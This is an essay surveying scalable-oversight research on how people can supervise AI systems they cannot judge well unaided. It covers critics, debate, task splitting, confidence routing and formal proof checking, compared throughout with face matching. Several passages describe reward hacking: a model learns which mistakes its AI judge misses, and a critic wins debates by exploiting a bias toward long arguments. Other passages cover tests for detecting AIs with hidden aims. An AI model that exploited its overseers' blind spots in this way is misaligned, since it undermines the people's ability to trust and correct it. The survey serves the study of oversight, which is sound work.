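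The strongest alternative is evidence that has nothing to do with the face, such as a fingerprint or an employer's records. A look-alike who fools both the algorithm and the officer is no more likely than any other stranger to have the right fingerprints. If ten impostors get past the face check and a fingerprint reader wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000, the chance that any of them will get through is about 1%. The agency needs fingerprints on file to do this. The reader will also refuse some honest people, so the agency should measure those errors too.

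## How can people supervise AI whose work they judge badly?

Fingerprints can show that a face match was wrong even when no officer could tell from the pictures. People who supervise a language model often have no independent check like this. If the model writes a research plan or a very long program, they may have to judge the work itself, and this gets harder as the model improves.

Their mistakes can also do lasting harm. Developers often train a model by asking people to rate its answers and then adjusting it to give more of the kind those people rate highly. Approving a convincing wrong answer therefore trains the model to produce more like it, unlike a border officer's mistake, which lets in one impostor.

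Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. Most of these methods give the person another AI to help check the work.

### Putting non-experts in charge

Researchers can't score a method for supervising AI on questions that nobody can answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, known as sandwiching, which uses a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts use the method to try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then check how well they did. The non-experts are in the position that everybody will be in if models come to outperform the best experts.

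Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried this with a chatbot of the time. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from specialist exams or about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could ask the chatbot anything. The questions' known answers replaced the experts' check.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
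|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone, which hardly ever happened in the face experiments. This was partly because they could test the chatbot's answers. Some asked it for a quotation from the story and then searched the text for it. Others asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

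The experiment was small, with results from only four people per task. The researchers left out one person from each group who had done far better than the rest without help. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, but a real supervisor would not. Even when the group vote was at the highest confidence on the scale, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions.

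The face-matching results suggest what to look for in experiments like this. Researchers should measure how well the judges do without help, and check whether the method makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more willing to agree with the AI. The people and the AI together should beat the AI alone. It also matters how much their errors overlap, and whether the judges faced real AI errors or ones that researchers invented.

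### Critiques written by AI

In the simplest method, a second model, called the critic, lists possible faults in an answer. A person then decides which of them are real.

At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to critique computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and then rank several critiques of the altered code. The model was trained to write critiques that would rank highly. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers did, although the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

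In one example, a program was supposed to let users open files only in a folder called "safedir". The critic pointed out that the program checked only the beginning of a file's address, so users could also open files in a folder with a similar name. A programmer who had missed this could confirm it in a minute by trying to open such a file.

Programmers who started from the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that did not exist. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they mainly filtered out false alarms, while the critic's comments largely determined which bugs were found. This method still assumes that the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but they only have to judge whether a particular complaint is true, rather than whether a whole program works.

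A critic's list of faults does not help the reviewer find faults missing from it. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had created each of the seven errors that every system missed by deleting information from a paper. Litvak did not count false complaints, so it is unclear how much a person would have had to read to find the real errors.

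Using several critics clearly helped in that test, but they may be less independent of one another than the same number of people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of human and AI reviews of scientific papers, found that AI reviewers' comments overlapped with one another much more than human reviewers' did.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers while a person, or a weaker AI, decides who is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may only need to follow the argument. The proposal depends on convincing lies being harder to tell than to refute, and on the judge not being swayed by the more skilful debater.

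In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

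Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When judges instead heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half of the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but it did not make them good judges. Random guessing would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50%, more than half of the improvement seen with debate. The percentages imply that only about 90 people judged these debates, too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than chance.

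Combining people's judgments helped here, as it does in face matching. Accuracy after the debate reached 65.3% when the researchers pooled people's answers and weighted each vote by confidence. Letting people discuss their answers did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges did much better than the people on the same statements. Five models, all weaker than the debaters, were right 85% to 93% of the time before they read any debate. The comparison is unfair to the people, because the researchers had not given these models false beliefs. But a developer would have got more accurate verdicts on these questions by asking one of the weaker models than by showing people a debate.

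Experiments in which both the debaters and the judge are AI show more clearly when debate works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model answer programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, debate made the judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones. Further rounds of argument added little to the gain from a single critique.

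Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. In the other two pairings, judges also checked less for themselves after reading a critique. In one of these, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked independently fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Where debate helped, the judges ended up about as accurate as the critic, so the developer could have used the critic's opinion alone.

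Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model was learning which mistakes the judge overlooked, a problem known as reward hacking. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

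The critic could also exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments. In early trials, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a limit of up to 150 words, but that stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults. The same model was both solver and critic, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles.

### Splitting the task into parts

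A person who cannot judge a whole answer may be able to check its parts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court claims that a creditor wins automatically if the other side does not respond. An AI system broke each case into legal requirements, such as whether the debtor's address was right, and cited the relevant passage in the documents for each. Reviewers became 6% more accurate and over 25% faster. They made fewer false findings without missing more, which suggests that their judgement improved and they did not just raise their threshold for making a finding.

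*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which models that disagree work together to find the simpler, checkable points their disagreement depends on. A weaker judge then decides those points.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had an AI model split each of the questions it was least sure about into about nine parts. The model answered the parts it was confident about, left the rest to a person, and combined everything into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual questions that needed a web search, but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because there were only 122 questions across eight tests.

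The method made no difference on the three deception tests, where people had to decide, for example, whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. The model had split up the subject of the conversation instead of the question people had to answer about it. If an AI with a hidden aim gave gardening advice, people received questions about gardening.

The method can also turn back into sequential review if the model answers most of the parts itself. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used a similar system that showed people its answers to the parts where its confidence was high. On one test, it filled in 96% of the parts. Across all the tests, groups of three people were right on 36% of the questions that the AI got wrong, but this fell to 22% when the questions were split.

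Even when a task is divided well, the person still has to make many small judgements, and each can go wrong. Someone who does each of 20 checks correctly 98% of the time will get all 20 right only 67% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore includes one error rate for how often a check lets a false claim through and another for how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

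### Combining ratings by confidence

A developer can also let an AI rate most answers and give people only those it is unsure about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* as part of their work on amplified oversight, their term for using AI to help people supervise AI better. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written for users was accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

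However, people were right 71.3% of the time on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using their votes for these sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw web pages and quotations that the AI had found.

People's accuracy depended heavily on what the AI showed them. When they saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly but worse on those it had misjudged. When they saw only the evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong (61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it). Showing them two opposing arguments, as in a short debate, made no clear difference in either case.

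This method depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and that about 125 of them, more than half, never reached a person because the AI was confident about those sentences. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

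Two later studies found much less benefit. Xu and colleagues combined people's and AI's answers to 952 questions and scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. On the tests of deception, the AI was no less confident when it was wrong than when it was right, so its confidence could not be used to choose which questions to pass to people.

Shi and colleagues used 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. They chose questions that AI often gets wrong. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% and the AI on 65.3%. The errors of the groups and the AI were less alike than those of two AI models (a correlation of 0.41, against 0.60), and someone who always knew whom to believe could have reached 78.0%. Part of that possible gain is luck, because a person who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right on half of the AI's errors. The researchers tried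 260 combinations of tests, confidence measures and partners. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than when relying on either the people or the AI, whichever was more accurate.

Shi and colleagues also showed people three possible answers from the AI, with reasons for each. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people were right on 21% of the questions the AI got wrong, down from 37%. They also recognised fewer dangerous plans (81%, down from 90%) and more safe ones. This looks like the shift in criterion that labels caused in face matching.

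### Which experiments pass?

The table applies the tests from face matching to the six experiments that had human judges and reported how an AI did by itself.

| Experiment | Judges measured unaided | Better judgement, not just agreement | Beat the AI alone | Overlap of errors measured | AI's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| McAleese and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Only on false alarms | No | Some |
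| Jain and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with evidence only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Mixed | No clear gain | Yes | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the experiment by Jain and colleagues passes every test. It had two advantages that a border officer lacks: the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and people could look up the facts. The result also changed when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters. The raters had had more practice by then, and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Combining their ratings with the AI's still helped, but showing them evidence no longer did, and showing them the AI's verdict and reasoning made them less accurate than they were unaided.

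### What happens as the gap grows?

The models in all of these experiments made many mistakes on the questions. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates what happens with stronger models by treating oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about one point in every eleven games.

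Researchers measured how well AI models of different ability played four games: debate, hiding a flaw in computer code, a war game, and Mafia, a party game in which some players conceal that they are killers. They then modelled a chain of supervision in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with the code and 9.4% in the war game. The rates fell further with stronger systems. No people took part, and because the games have different rules, the figures do not show that debate is the best method. They do suggest that a developer should not expect supervision that works today to keep working with a much more capable model.

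Newer results are more complicated. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was easier to fool, but that another round of debate could make up for this. The three pairings that benefited from debate in Elasky and colleagues' experiment included the most capable models, because their critics had more to offer the judge. As models improve, critics will improve faster than the people judging them, so people will increasingly accept the critics' word and human supervision will be only as good as the critics.

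### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a developer can have a computer check an AI's proof instead of relying on a person's judgement. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The publication Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to finish it.

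Nobody had to read the whole proof. A proof in Lean consists of steps that each follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks each step. Fluent writing does not affect the result, and the check is as reliable after a million lines as at the start. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

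People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The checker verifies only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. If a definition in that statement were slightly wrong, the computer could approve a valid proof of a different and perhaps much easier theorem. People also have to check that the file does not assume anything unproved. But the statement and its definitions are much shorter than the proof, and experts can agree on them before anyone has an answer that might sway them.

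The same approach can work for software, though writing the statement to be proved is often harder. Suppose a manager asks for proof that a program always returns a list of names in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list meets this requirement. Somebody has to notice that the manager also needs to require every original name to appear in the result.

No such checker exists for claims that people cannot state formally, or that depend on facts outside the computer. Lean cannot establish that two photographs show the same person, that a patient has a particular disease, that a research plan is promising, or that a summary is fair. An AI's honesty is also hard to check, because nobody has a formal definition of deception that covers everything an agent might do. For these questions, developers still depend on human judgement, other AI systems, or waiting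 to see what happens.

### Is face matching a fair comparison?

Face matching may well make supervising AI look harder than it is. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people could question the chatbot and check its quotations, and they outperformed it. An officer cannot do either with a face. Fact-checkers also improved with practice, whereas long-serving passport officers were no better than their newer colleagues.

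People may even have an advantage in spotting deception. Xu and colleagues found that groups of people did about as well as the AI on one test of spotting hidden aims in conversation (83.3% against 81.7%), but were less accurate on the other two tests of deception. People noticed attempts at manipulation, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats, so people can still catch things the AI misses even when they are less accurate.

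However, giving people more to read did not reliably help them. When the AI gave reasons for its answers, people caught fewer of its errors, as they did when a label told them that two faces matched. The aids that worked best gave people something to check for themselves, such as a quotation or a passage in a court document. Face matching is therefore a poor guide to tasks where people have such evidence and time to use it, but a better guide to tasks where they have to rely on an overall impression.

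Supervising AI is also harder than checking faces in some ways. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose the skill to supervise AI as they hand over more work. They also warn of a vicious circle in which developers use the approvals of inattentive supervisors to train the next version.

A model rewarded for a judge's approval can learn which mistakes that judge will miss, whereas a face recognition algorithm doesn't learn which look-alikes a particular officer will miss. Without a critic, the model trained by Kenton and colleagues learned this about its AI judge. In the six experiments with human judges, nobody trained the model against the people judging it, so the results don't show how well those people would have coped with a model that had learned their weaknesses.
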